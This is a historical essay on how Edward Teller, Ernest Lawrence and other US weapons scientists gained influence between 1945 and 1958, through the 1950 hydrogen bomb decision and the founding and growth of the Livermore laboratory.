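# Weapons scientists whose influence grew by serving state nuclear priorities

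## The question, the institutions and the hydrogen bomb decision, 1945–1950

Scientists have advised the United States government on nuclear weapons since before the first bomb existed. They designed the wartime bombs in the Manhattan Project, the army's secret programme, and afterwards many stayed on as consultants, laboratory directors and members of official committees. The familiar histories are about those who came to oppose further weapons and suffered for it, especially J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who lost his security clearance in 1954. His colleagues Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and John von Neumann pressed for more weapons, and over the following decade they acquired laboratories, government posts and meetings with presidents. Governments may have picked advisers who already agreed with them, or the advisers may have changed what governments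 wanted. The second possibility would make their influence more interesting, especially to the companies that now build advanced AI partly to gain a say in policy.

Scientists' dissent began before Hiroshima. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned the War Department that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and asked for a demonstration of the bomb instead. The next month Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons, collected signatures for a petition to President Truman. Neither effort changed how the bomb was used. After the war many of the scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy, and some also promoted world government. The magazine Inkstick describes four men at the Oak Ridge uranium works in Tennessee who wrote to 154 public figures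 about world government and received more than 100 replies. The United States presented its official plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In November 1949 the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) was still carrying proposals from members who thought their government was wrong to offer that plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, but by then the scientists' dissent had little influence on which weapons the country built.

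### Who decided

That power lay with several bodies that wanted different things. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency of five commissioners, took over the bomb plants and laboratories from the army in 1947. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, wanted the commission to have a say in how many weapons the country needed and what they were for, but it rarely did. The armed services set the requirements through the Joint Chiefs of Staff and shared little of their reasoning. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, recounts that Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson would not let the commission, as the "producer" of weapons, join the military "consumer" in deciding how many to order.

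Congress had its own centre of power in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives under Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut. The law obliged the AEC to keep the committee fully informed, and the committee used what it learned to press for more weapons. In July 1949, before anyone knew of a Soviet bomb, McMahon wrote to Johnson that strategic bombing with nuclear weapons had become the nation's first line of defence. He was prepared to argue from this that the country could never have enough nuclear weapons.

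The scientists formally advised the AEC through the General Advisory Committee (GAC), which Oppenheimer chaired. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) quotes the statute that created the committee, which called for nine members to advise the AEC on "scientific and technical matters". The committee had no authority over anyone, and its influence came from its members' reputations, which were very great in 1949, and from the commissioners' habit of deferring to them.

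### Fission bombs and the "Super"

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting the heavy nuclei of uranium 235 or plutonium. Each split frees neutrons that split more nuclei, and the chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. The material is scarce and expensive, and it starts to react by itself once enough of it is in one place, so there is a practical limit to the size of such a bomb.

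A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, fuses light nuclei instead. The main fuel in the 1949 scheme was deuterium, a form of hydrogen that makes up about one part in five thousand of ordinary hydrogen and is easy to separate. Deuterium fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees. A fission bomb might supply that heat, but since early 1944 physicists at Los Alamos had worried that the deuterium would lose heat too fast to burn (Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989). They proposed adding tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Tritium had to be made in a reactor, using neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for fission bombs. This trade-off recurred throughout the 1949 debate.

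If the fuel could be ignited, a designer could make the explosion as large as desired by adding more deuterium. Physicists called the proposed weapon the Super and expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs. The area a blast destroys grows only as roughly the two-thirds power of the yield, so 100 times the energy destroys about 20 times the area, and 1,000 times the energy about 100 times. Opponents could argue that many small bombs use their energy more efficiently than one large one, and advocates could argue that a single aircraft could now do as much damage as a fleet. Nobody had a workable design in 1949, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find one until 1951.

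### What counts as influence

A scientist can be influential in at least four senses, and may be influential in some but not others. The case of Lilienthal, who opposed the Super, and Lawrence, who wanted it, shows how much a person's influence can differ from one sense to another.

| Measure | What it covers | Lilienthal, early 1950 | Lawrence, early 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to decision-makers | Who will meet the adviser and listen | Saw Truman on the day of the decision | Had seen AEC commissioners, Pentagon officials and McMahon |
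| Office held | Formal post and its powers | Chairman of the AEC | Director of a university laboratory |
| Resources controlled | Money, staff, machines | The national weapons laboratories and bomb plants | His Berkeley laboratory, plus a very large new accelerator from February |
| Decisions changed | What the government would otherwise have done differently | Some delay, at most | Disputed |

An adviser's access, office and resources can be traced in diaries and budgets. Showing that the adviser changed a decision is much harder, because it requires guessing what would have happened without them.

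### The campaign for the Super

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, about two to three years earlier than American intelligence had predicted, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The news added to a series of earlier events that the physicist Herbert York lists in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*: the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade in 1948, then the fall of Peking early in 1949.

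People outside science were the first to propose the Super as the answer. On 29 September McMahon read the commissioners a paper by William Borden, the Joint Committee's staff director, which called for a thermonuclear weapon carried by a nuclear-powered aeroplane. The next day Lewis Strauss, a commissioner with a naval background, dictated a memorandum to his colleagues arguing that the United States had lost its absolute superiority and could recover it only by a "quantum jump" in weapons. Strauss doubted that the rest of the commission would agree, and on 5 October he raised the matter over lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing of the Super. The president wanted Strauss to force the question up to the White House quickly.

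The scientists began their own campaign separately the following day. At the Berkeley faculty club, the chemist Wendell Latimer told Lawrence that the Russians might skip ahead to a thermonuclear weapon. Lawrence, a Nobel laureate who had invented the cyclotron and built the Radiation Laboratory around it, took up the idea with his colleague Luis Alvarez, and the two flew that night to see Teller at Los Alamos. There they found that the theorists were still setting up calculations for a computer that von Neumann had not finished building, and that there was no weapon yet to engineer. Teller suggested that they persuade the AEC to build a heavy-water reactor to make the large quantities of tritium the Super would need.

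By Saturday 8 October Lawrence and Alvarez were at AEC headquarters. Over the next three days they saw the commission's staff, the Pentagon's deputy for atomic energy, McMahon and then the commissioners one by one. Alvarez correctly judged that Lilienthal, the AEC chairman, was almost repelled by the proposal. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) quotes Lilienthal's diary for that month, where he wrote that Lawrence and his allies "can only be described as drooling at the prospect". Lawrence also asked General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the armed forces' special weapons project, to help get the Joint Chiefs to state a military requirement for the bomb.

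Oppenheimer saw the effect within two weeks. In a letter of 21 October to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the GAC, he called Lawrence and Teller "two experienced promoters". He was not sure that the bomb would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart". His concern was that congressmen and officers had seized on it as the answer to the Russian advance. He also wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, a point his later accusers tended to leave out.

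### What the advisory committee said

The GAC met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. Eight of the nine members attended; the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Sweden. They first heard from George Kennan of the State Department on Soviet intentions and from the Joint Chiefs. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told them that the Super's main advantage would be psychological.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for studies of more plants to make bomb material, greater effort on tactical atomic weapons and a new reactor with plenty of spare neutrons. Its members agreed that the country should not commit itself to an all-out effort on the Super. Their technical objections were that the design needed tritium in amounts nobody could yet produce, that the theory was very uncertain, and that only a full explosion would show whether a given model worked. Even so, they gave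 a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex that asked for an unqualified renunciation. They argued that the only reason to build so large a bomb was to devastate a vast area at one stroke, and that a decision to use it would be a decision to kill enormous numbers of civilians. It might become "a weapon of genocide". They doubted that American work would deter the Russians from doing the same. If the Russians built and used a Super, they argued, the United States could retaliate on a comparable scale with its existing atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the United States could set an example that would put some limit on the totality of war.

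Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, wrote a separate annex. They used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

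The committee's unanimity was partly luck. Seaborg had written beforehand that he would need to hear good arguments before he could bring himself to recommend against the programme. Lilienthal believed that a substantial minority had leaned towards the Super on the Saturday, and he credited Conant with persuading the committee against it. When the members reviewed the report in December, though, none wished to change his view.

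McMahon complained afterwards that the scientists had strayed beyond their competence into morals and politics. Hewlett and Duncan partly agree. They judge that the opponents gave up their immunity as technical advisers by arguing on other grounds, and so exposed themselves to political attack. But the AEC had asked for such arguments. In its letter to Oppenheimer before the meeting, it asked whether the nation would use such a weapon if it had one, and what the weapon would be worth compared with fission bombs.

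### The case for building it

Teller had set out his reasoning four years earlier, in a letter to Fermi of October 1945 that Galison and Bernstein print. If the weapon was possible, he wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it"; scientists could only delay it by some years. He also thought that international control would have a sounder basis if governments knew the full extent of what they had to control. Members of the Joint Committee who met him in the autumn of 1949 reported that he was concerned about going ahead without considering how or when the bomb would be used. He suggested announcing the programme as an ultimatum, to take effect if Moscow refused international control.

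Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States should be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that a "government of atheists" would not give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. He also pointed out that in June 1945 a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi had itself recommended work on thermonuclear reactions, knowing that these might multiply the power of a bomb a thousandfold.

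McMahon wrote the fullest rebuttal of the GAC in a long letter of 21 November, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He argued that the committee contradicted itself by holding both that the Super was different in kind from an atomic bomb and that atomic bombs could answer it adequately. By his figures, it would take 143 fission bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, or between either of them and the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo.

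The charge of inconsistency has some force, but a weapon can be uniquely horrible and still add little to an arsenal that already destroys cities. Fermi argued in December that very few targets were large enough to need a Super. By McMahon's own figures, Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad 110. Paul Fine of the AEC's staff calculated that, unless the Supers were very large, they would ruin scarcely more ground than the fission bombs that the same reactors and uranium could have produced.

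The advocates judged the Soviet programme better than the opponents did. The six signatories of the majority annex thought it by no means certain that the Russians would have a Super within a decade. But both countries had already studied the problem seriously, and both started high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel in 1953. The United States never offered a mutual pledge, so we don't know whether one would have slowed that work.

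Of the main scientists, only Teller held a consistent position on the hydrogen bomb. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) sorted the scientists into "two main camps", as many other accounts have, but Galison and Bernstein challenge that division. Oppenheimer and Fermi backed the Super during the war, then turned against it on moral grounds late in 1945, and Lawrence joined them in opposing it. From 1947 until the Soviet test, Oppenheimer and Conant endorsed the AEC's thermonuclear work despite some doubts. In 1949 they returned to opposing the bomb, while Lawrence came to support it. The government therefore had not chosen Oppenheimer's committee for its opposition to the hydrogen bomb, or Lawrence for his support of it.

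### From the commission to the president

The AEC's commissioners could not agree, and Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against development at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. The memorandum also warned Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that the Joint Committee would soon act. Truman referred the question to a special committee of Lilienthal, Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson.

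Meanwhile, opinion in the Pentagon hardened. As late as 3 November, Strauss had remarked that the AEC did not know whether the military wanted the hydrogen bomb. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Johnson that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to possess the weapon, and that this outweighed any moral objection. In January they wrote a critique of the GAC's position, and Bradley presented its substance to the Joint Committee. Lilienthal asked permission to show the paper to Oppenheimer. He was told that Truman regarded it as confidential advice to the president, so the country's senior nuclear scientists had no chance to reply to it.

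On 31 January 1950 the special committee met, approved a recommendation that Acheson's staff had drafted, and walked over to the White House at about 12.35. Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, but Truman interrupted him. Truman said a quiet examination might have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had not let the secret out in November, but there was now so much excitement that he had no choice but to go ahead. The committee left before 12.45. That afternoon Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the AEC would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

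### How far the scientists moved Truman

By the end of January nearly everyone with power over the decision favoured developing the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Duncan call Truman's decision to proceed the only one possible under the circumstances. On the day he announced it, Truman cited Russian behaviour and public excitement and mentioned no scientist. The order of events also counts against giving Lawrence and Teller the main credit. Borden and Strauss had both proposed the Super a week before Lawrence and Alvarez set out for Washington, and the president had heard of it from Souers. McMahon had wanted more bombs of every sort since the summer.

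Some evidence, however, suggests that scientists did influence the decision. The Super's backers in Washington could not judge its feasibility themselves, and the GAC had told them that it might take five years and might fail. McMahon dismissed that estimate as an attempt to dampen urgency and told Truman that success was highly probable and could come in early 1952. Such optimism needed scientific support to be credible. When the Joint Committee met on 20 January, members who had been to Los Alamos assured the others that the Super was at least theoretically feasible, and Hewlett and Duncan credit Teller with removing their doubts. Scientists may also have helped change the military's mind. John Manley, the GAC's secretary, claimed that military leaders had seen no need for a superweapon before 23 September, and Lawrence had gone to the Pentagon in October to create a requirement. The evidence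 about the military is limited, because Manley was a partisan and the Soviet test alone could explain the change.

The Soviet test and Congress would probably have produced some hydrogen bomb programme in any case, and Lawrence and Teller probably made it come sooner and with more confidence behind it. McMahon would have faced more difficulty that winter if every prominent nuclear physicist had sided with Oppenheimer, but it is doubtful that he would have lost. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman, under pressure from McMahon, complained of being "blitzed".

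The opponents had some effect. Lilienthal told Acheson that nobody would have considered the larger questions if the AEC had endorsed the Super in November, and he seems to have been right. In January the Joint Chiefs themselves said that no "crash" programme was needed, and the draft that reached the special committee proposed only a test of feasibility. It also proposed a review of national strategy, which Truman ordered the same day and which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The draft would have put off any decision on producing the bomb until that review was complete, but Secretary Johnson had the clause struck out and Acheson did not resist.

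Lilienthal told the GAC the news that afternoon. Some members thought they should resign, and he urged them not to do so so soon that it would look like a protest. Oppenheimer stayed on as the committee's chairman. Lilienthal left the AEC in February, as he had already planned, and Truman later gave its chairmanship to Dean, one of the two commissioners who had favoured the bomb.

Lawrence never got his reactor, because the GAC had recommended that the Argonne laboratory near Chicago design it. He had a substitute ready, a giant linear accelerator that could make tritium or plutonium without a reactor. Hacker notes that Lawrence's laboratory had done little military work since 1945 because none suited its skills. Little more than a week after Truman's announcement, the AEC approved a full-size prototype of the accelerator's front end. The prototype was too big for Berkeley, so Lawrence put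 it on a disused naval air station forty miles away, at Livermore.

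## How Livermore became the second weapons laboratory, 1950–1958

Lawrence's accelerator at Livermore failed, but it left the AEC with a large site, some usable buildings and a link to Lawrence's staff. In September 1952 the site became the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory, and by the end of the 1960s its staff had designed most of the warheads in the American strategic stockpile. The AEC and its advisers had refused for most of a year to create such a laboratory. Edward Teller usually gets the credit for overcoming their resistance, though he had help from the Air Force and Congress and benefited from a much smaller proposal than his own.

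### An accelerator and a measuring team

The machine was code-named the Materials Testing Accelerator, or MTA, to hide its purpose. Its beam would knock neutrons out of a target, and these could turn even depleted uranium, a waste product, into plutonium. This cost more than using a reactor, but in 1950 the main known sources of uranium were few and abroad. The University of California would not run what was really a factory, so Lawrence persuaded Standard Oil to form a subsidiary that would. Linear accelerators at the time were typically a few feet across. The MTA prototype was sixty feet across and sixty feet long, and the production machine planned for Missouri would have been a quarter of a mile long.

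The prototype began tests early in 1952 and never ran without trouble. By then prospectors had found large uranium deposits on the Colorado plateau, and new reactors in South Carolina would soon make the same materials much more cheaply. The AEC ended the programme that August. Hacker quotes Lawrence's later estimate that MTA had saved at least a year, perhaps two, in developing the weapons laboratory.

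Herbert York, a physicist who had completed his doctorate under Lawrence in 1949, brought the first weapons work to the site. After hearing that the hydrogen bomb programme was short of staff, he flew to Los Alamos in February 1950 with a colleague, Hugh Bradner, to offer help. They came back with a million-dollar experiment for Operation Greenhouse, a series of four nuclear tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1951. The third test, George, would use a large fission explosion to ignite a small quantity of thermonuclear fuel. York and Bradner's team had to determine the burning fuel's temperature from the soft X-rays it gave off. They tried out the electronics and a 200-foot vacuum pipe at Livermore, then shipped the equipment to Enewetak atoll.

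George exploded on 9 May 1951 with a force of 225 kilotons, more than ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The blast destroyed the detectors in a fraction of a second, but buried cables had already carried the readings to a distant recording station. The experiment was a complete success, but the team broke up within months because nobody assigned it another experiment. Its members were mostly young and unknown. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, later remembered them as "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows".

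### Teller leaves Los Alamos

By the time of the George test, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had made its design obsolete. In March 1951 they proposed getting round the loss of heat that had defeated the old Super by using radiation from the fission explosion to compress the fusion fuel before it burned, because dense fuel reacts faster. A weapon of this kind has two parts, a fission "primary" and a separate "secondary" that holds the fusion fuel and usually supplies most of the energy. Los Alamos began building a test device called Mike, which weighed more than 80 tons and was far too big to drop from an aircraft.

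Teller's share of the credit for the idea is still disputed. Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos from 1945, wrote in 1954 that if Teller was the bomb's father, Ulam deserved credit for "putting the gleam in his eye". *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) reprints the remark among Bradbury's angry notes on a magazine article praising Teller.

The two men had already fallen out over how to run the work. Teller offered to stay if Bradbury made him head of a separate thermonuclear division. Bradbury told the AEC at the end of March that most of his scientists would rather Teller remained in Chicago than have the laboratory rearranged to suit him. Shortly before the George test, Teller sent Dean a 13-page plan for a rival laboratory. It called for 50 scientists to begin with, $4–5 million of equipment in the first year, and a site at Boulder, Colorado, according to *Notes for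 Chapter Fourteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Teller thought some work could begin by December and the laboratory could be running fairly routinely by the following summer.

Teller left Los Alamos for the University of Chicago that autumn. "I could not decently argue for a second laboratory while staying at Los Alamos," he told Lewis Strauss in 1956. In *Starting Livermore*, an interview recorded in 1996, he argued more generally that science normally corrects its mistakes through wide discussion, but secrecy had limited discussion of the hydrogen bomb to a few people, who had almost stopped its development. Since the government could not open the subject to everyone, he said, the best safeguard was to have two groups competing.

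### Why the commission refused

The AEC and the GAC had practical reasons to reject a second laboratory. Los Alamos was preparing Mike, which Bradbury gave only an even chance of working, and estimates of its yield ran from one megaton to fifty. A new laboratory would have needed physicists with weapons experience just when Los Alamos could least spare them. Teller had proposed a site and a budget but had no staff ready to start. Enrico Fermi, a close friend of his, remarked that Teller had very little grasp of the work needed to turn a brilliant idea into a finished weapon.

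Some of the reluctance may have come from dislike of the weapon itself. Tom Ramos, who worked at Livermore for many years and writes as its champion, recounts in *The Second Weapons Lab* that the GAC recommended a thermonuclear test in October 1951 but still opposed further thermonuclear research. When Teller put his case to the committee in December, it turned him down, and Oppenheimer's summary of the meeting did not mention the discussion. But Oppenheimer and Dean both dropped their opposition a few months later, when someone offered them a laboratory with a site and a staff, which suggests that stopping hydrogen bombs was not their main aim.

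### Murray, Lawrence and York

Thomas Murray, one of the five AEC commissioners, disagreed with his colleagues. That same December he went to Berkeley and asked Lawrence about setting up a second laboratory nearby. Lawrence agreed that thermonuclear work was going too slowly and liked the idea of building on the Greenhouse team. Murray asked him whether he would lead the effort himself for six months to a year, and noted in his diary that Lawrence "offered no strenuous objection".

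Lawrence sent York, who had gone back to teaching and research, to visit Teller and others who wanted a second laboratory. York's first notes, from January 1952, were cautious. His first formal plan called for 81 people, who would mainly provide measuring instruments for Los Alamos's tests and might "contribute to longer range development of new ideas". He also included research on fusion energy, partly to attract recruits who might not come for weapons work alone. Lawrence told one of his staff that the laboratory he had in mind would not build bombs. In February he showed Teller round Livermore. Teller still wanted something more ambitious but did not object to working there.

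York's plan changed the argument because it removed the practical objections. Teller had asked the AEC to found an institution without a settled site or director. Lawrence was offering to extend an existing university contract on land the AEC already owned, using people who had just done well in the Pacific. In 1954 both Dean and Oppenheimer testified that this combination had persuaded them. They had some reason to say so. Oppenheimer was by then answering charges that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and Dean probably would not have wanted to say that the Air Force had forced the decision on him.

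### The Air Force and the Joint Committee

The armed services were asking for more than Los Alamos could easily supply. The Strategic Air Command wanted bombs of about a megaton. The Army wanted small battlefield weapons after Chinese attacks nearly destroyed the Eighth Army in Korea, and the Navy wanted bombs that carrier aircraft could deliver. Some officers therefore had their own reasons to want another laboratory.

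Teller reached them through David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who had worked on radar with Luis Alvarez during the war. According to Ramos, Griggs brought Teller on to the Air Force's scientific board, introduced him to General James Doolittle, and with Doolittle arranged for him to brief Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, in March 1952. Teller took with him Ernest Plesset of RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force and was studying what very large weapons could do. The Air Force also looked into setting up its own laboratory near Chicago, and Griggs had Pentagon lawyers check whether the law allowed it.

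The Pentagon was already interested in large bombs, and Teller and Griggs helped to put that interest into words. *Brotherhood of the Bomb* records that Griggs drafted Lovett's memorandum on the subject. At the end of March Lovett's deputy, William Foster, asked for a meeting of the National Security Council's special committee, which had advised Truman on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense*, Foster accepted that the existing programme was "a satisfactory response to the Presidential Directive". He still wanted a larger effort, because the new approach might well succeed and it would take a long time to organise the people and facilities to exploit it. He wrote that about 100 deliverable weapons would be of the greatest military significance, and that it would be disastrous if the Russians had them first.

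Senator McMahon and William Borden of the Joint Committee had favoured expanding the whole nuclear programme since 1949, and their staff kept in close touch with Teller. On 3 April a staff member reported that Teller was "somewhat discouraged", because he had been trying to keep out of people's way and was merely obeying orders. But when Foster's request arrived, Dean wrote in his diary that "Teller has end-runned it again" and complained that the people at the top did not understand the subject.

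Teller also briefed the National Security Council group, with Dean, the AEC's chairman, present. The Defense Department's representative said he was dissatisfied with the thermonuclear work at Los Alamos and wanted a second laboratory, and Secretary of State Acheson supported him. Dean could now expect either a second laboratory under the AEC or a continuing fight with the Pentagon, and perhaps a rival Air Force laboratory. On 27 May the commissioners voted to ask the University of California to carry out instrument work and component tests for the thermonuclear programme.

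Teller refused to accept this. He thought the AEC was staging a charade to satisfy the Pentagon, and he threatened to leave unless the laboratory could design thermonuclear weapons. Lawrence talked him out of leaving. Dean gave way because Teller now had admirers in the Pentagon whom Dean did not want to antagonise. But Dean declined to write a charter, and said on 8 September that it would be impossible. The laboratory worked under an unwritten rule that it should not duplicate Los Alamos's designs or compete with Los Alamos for staff or scarce materials.

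### Whose laboratory was it?

The traditional story runs from the spring of 1951 to the spring of 1952 and sets Teller and the Air Force against Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC. Hacker, who worked from the laboratory's archives, calls it partisan and incomplete rather than wrong. He begins in 1949 and gives Lawrence and York the central roles. In his account, MTA provided the site and Greenhouse the people, and without them the AEC would have had no easy way to satisfy its critics. Ramos also puts Lawrence at the centre, but for a different reason. He notes that a physicist in Chicago could not simply walk in and brief the secretary of defense, and suggests that Griggs was acting on what he heard from his friends Alvarez and Lawrence. Ramos admits he knows of no records of those conversations, so this part is a guess.

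Hacker is persuasive about why the second laboratory went to Livermore, but less so about the AEC's decision to accept one at all. He himself writes that by early 1952 the commission could no longer resist the pressure from Teller and the Air Force. Dean had known about Lawrence's offer for weeks before the March briefings and had not taken it up. Lawrence's proposal probably decided where the laboratory went and who ran it, while the pressure from Washington made the commission accept one that year.

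The plan also did not stay modest. *Thermonuclear Weapon Capability*, an AEC progress report from soon after the opening, already gave the Livermore group the task of developing new weapon designs as well as instruments, and forecast growth to about 1,200 people by July 1954. York may have been sincere about his figure of 81, since Lawrence had taught him to start small and grow, but the low figure also helped win approval from people who would have refused a laboratory of 1,200.

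Teller and Lawrence gained their laboratory by serving some parts of the government over the objections of another. They went round the AEC, which Congress had put in charge of nuclear weapons work, and served the wishes of the Air Force, the Joint Committee and one dissenting commissioner, who had enough power to overrule it. The president's order of January 1950 did not require a second laboratory, since even Foster agreed that the existing programme satisfied it. Because authority over nuclear weapons was divided, a weapons advocate who disagreed with the agency he formally answered to could usually find another powerful body that wanted what he was offering.

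That spring Teller was useful to the Air Force in a way that Oppenheimer was not. Oppenheimer had taken part in a study that recommended small battlefield weapons for the defence of Europe. The Army might have welcomed that advice, but it had no quarrel with the AEC comparable to the Air Force's.

### Failures and growth

The laboratory opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 employees, about 50 of them still in Berkeley. York, who was 30, ran it from the start but did not receive the title of director until 1954. Teller had no line authority, but he was there daily and strongly influenced which projects it pursued. The old barracks had no air conditioning, and Physics and History's *Legacies*, another of Ramos's essays, describes draftsmen sweating onto their blueprints. On John von Neumann's advice, the laboratory ordered a large computer almost immediately. RAND analysts were based at the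 laboratory and worked alongside the physicists.

Two months after Livermore opened, Los Alamos successfully tested a hydrogen device called Mike. The strongest argument for a second laboratory had been that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, but it had now built one without any design help from Livermore. Los Alamos also produced the first deliverable hydrogen bombs, which the military tested in the Pacific in 1954.

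Livermore tested its first device, an unusual fission design, in Nevada on 31 March 1953. The explosion should have vaporised the 90-metre steel tower that held the device. Science & Technology Review (2002), the laboratory's own magazine, quotes the deputy test director's report that more than half of the tower "remained standing". Another Nevada test that year and one at Bikini in 1954 also fell far short of their expected yields. Bradbury blamed the designers for not calculating patiently or accurately enough. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Livermore's official histories do not deny the failures.

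The failures did not slow its growth.

| Date | Staff | Annual budget | Weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1952 | 123 | $600,000 (projected) | Support for Los Alamos's tests |
| 1954 | Well over 1,000 | $14 million | Failed tests in Nevada and at Bikini |
| 1958 | 3,000 | $55 million | Warheads for all three services |

A new laboratory could expect some failures, and Livermore's sponsors had asked for bolder designs than Los Alamos would try. The AEC had planned the expansion before Livermore fired its first device, so money on this scale was evidently not a reward for results. The Joint Committee had also hoped from the start that the Livermore group would suggest broader programmes.

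Los Alamos, meanwhile, did not get public credit for its success. In September 1954 *Life* magazine and a popular book by James Shepley and Clay Blair said that Los Alamos had neglected the hydrogen bomb until Teller rescued it. Bradbury called only the second press conference of his career. He pointed out that his laboratory had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon then in existence, and that President Eisenhower had just given it a citation. Meade judges that he changed very few minds.

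### Nobska and Polaris

York began looking for other customers in August 1953, when he asked the AEC for permission to work on small fission weapons for air-defence missiles and the Army's artillery shells. A small fission device could also serve as the primary of a hydrogen bomb, making the whole weapon lighter. The work began to produce results in 1955, when Livermore's fission designs succeeded in Nevada. Its thermonuclear designs succeeded in the Pacific a year later. The laboratory's first assignment, shared with Los Alamos, was a warhead for Regulus II, a Navy cruise missile that never went into service. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) describes the laboratory as still "a relatively marginal player" until 1957.

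The Navy gave Livermore a larger opportunity. In the summer of 1956, a National Academy of Sciences committee on undersea warfare held a study at Nobska Point, Massachusetts. The Navy was then planning to put a large liquid-fuelled missile to sea, which would be dangerous to keep in a submarine. A smaller solid-fuelled missile would be safer but could not lift any existing thermonuclear warhead. Teller told the participants that the weapon designers could make a light enough warhead by the time the missile was ready.

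He had some technical grounds for the promise. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* record that a few days earlier York had told the AEC that Livermore was close to a small hydrogen bomb, based on two ideas that had done well in Nevada. One, called Robin, was an egg-shaped primary small enough for a missile's narrow nose. The other, Tuba, was a spherical secondary with a shell of enriched uranium around the fusion fuel. The uranium added energy by fission, and York expected the design to double the yield-to-weight ratio of existing bombs, though it would also produce much more fallout.

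In June 1957 the Navy chose Livermore to design the warhead for its new Polaris missile. That same month Lawrence and Teller described "clean" bombs with hardly any fission at the White House. Livermore first proved the warhead design in tests in 1958, and the first submarine went on patrol with 16 armed missiles in November 1960, ahead of the most optimistic schedule. In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris across the Pacific with a live warhead, which exploded as intended.

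York left for a post in Washington in March 1958, and Teller succeeded him as director. York later became a critic of the weapons race he had helped to run. The laboratory no longer depended on goodwill towards its founders, because the Navy was waiting for its warheads.

### Was the competition worth having?

The best argument for Livermore is its work on Polaris. A missile submarine is hard to find, so an enemy could not expect to destroy the whole American force in a surprise attack, and the United States would have less reason to launch in haste. Teller himself made this argument. Kent Johnson, a manager in Livermore's weapons programme, told Science & Technology Review that most later American strategic warheads followed the small, light designs that began with Polaris. Ramos argues more broadly that the country was fortunate to have physicists, engineers and RAND's strategists brought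 together in one place.

Livermore deserves credit for the Polaris warhead, but Los Alamos had more experience and a better record in 1956, and might have built a light warhead if the Navy had pressed it to. It might also have taken longer, since it was busy and had less need to gamble. Teller's argument about error applies here, because two groups with different habits are less likely to miss the same possibility. They can also check each other's work, though not always well. Washington Monthly reports that Livermore scientists later reviewed a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, and wrongly concluded that it was unsafe. The magazine also quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who learned about the faults of Livermore's projects by asking people at Los Alamos.

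Critics object that a second laboratory gave the country a permanent lobby for new weapons. The unwritten rule of 1952 that Livermore should not copy Los Alamos made this more likely. Livermore had to keep offering the armed services something different, and each new assignment employed more people who would need another one afterwards. Sybil Francis's MIT thesis on the two laboratories, *Warhead politics*, traces their strategies to military demand, the rule against duplication, congressional support for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". Zupo's student thesis, *Eternal Hunger*, goes further and treats Livermore itself as a driver of the present arms race.

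York's proposal of 1953 fits the critics' account, since he was looking for work that his laboratory could do. So does Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered ramjet engine for unmanned aircraft that Livermore began developing for the Air Force in the 1950s. The prototype passed its first tests in 1964, and a week later the Defense Department cancelled the project because it had no need for such an engine. The government could still refuse the engine, but it did so only after the laboratory had spent years on it. Livermore also added about a thousand employees between 1958 and 1961, when the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons.

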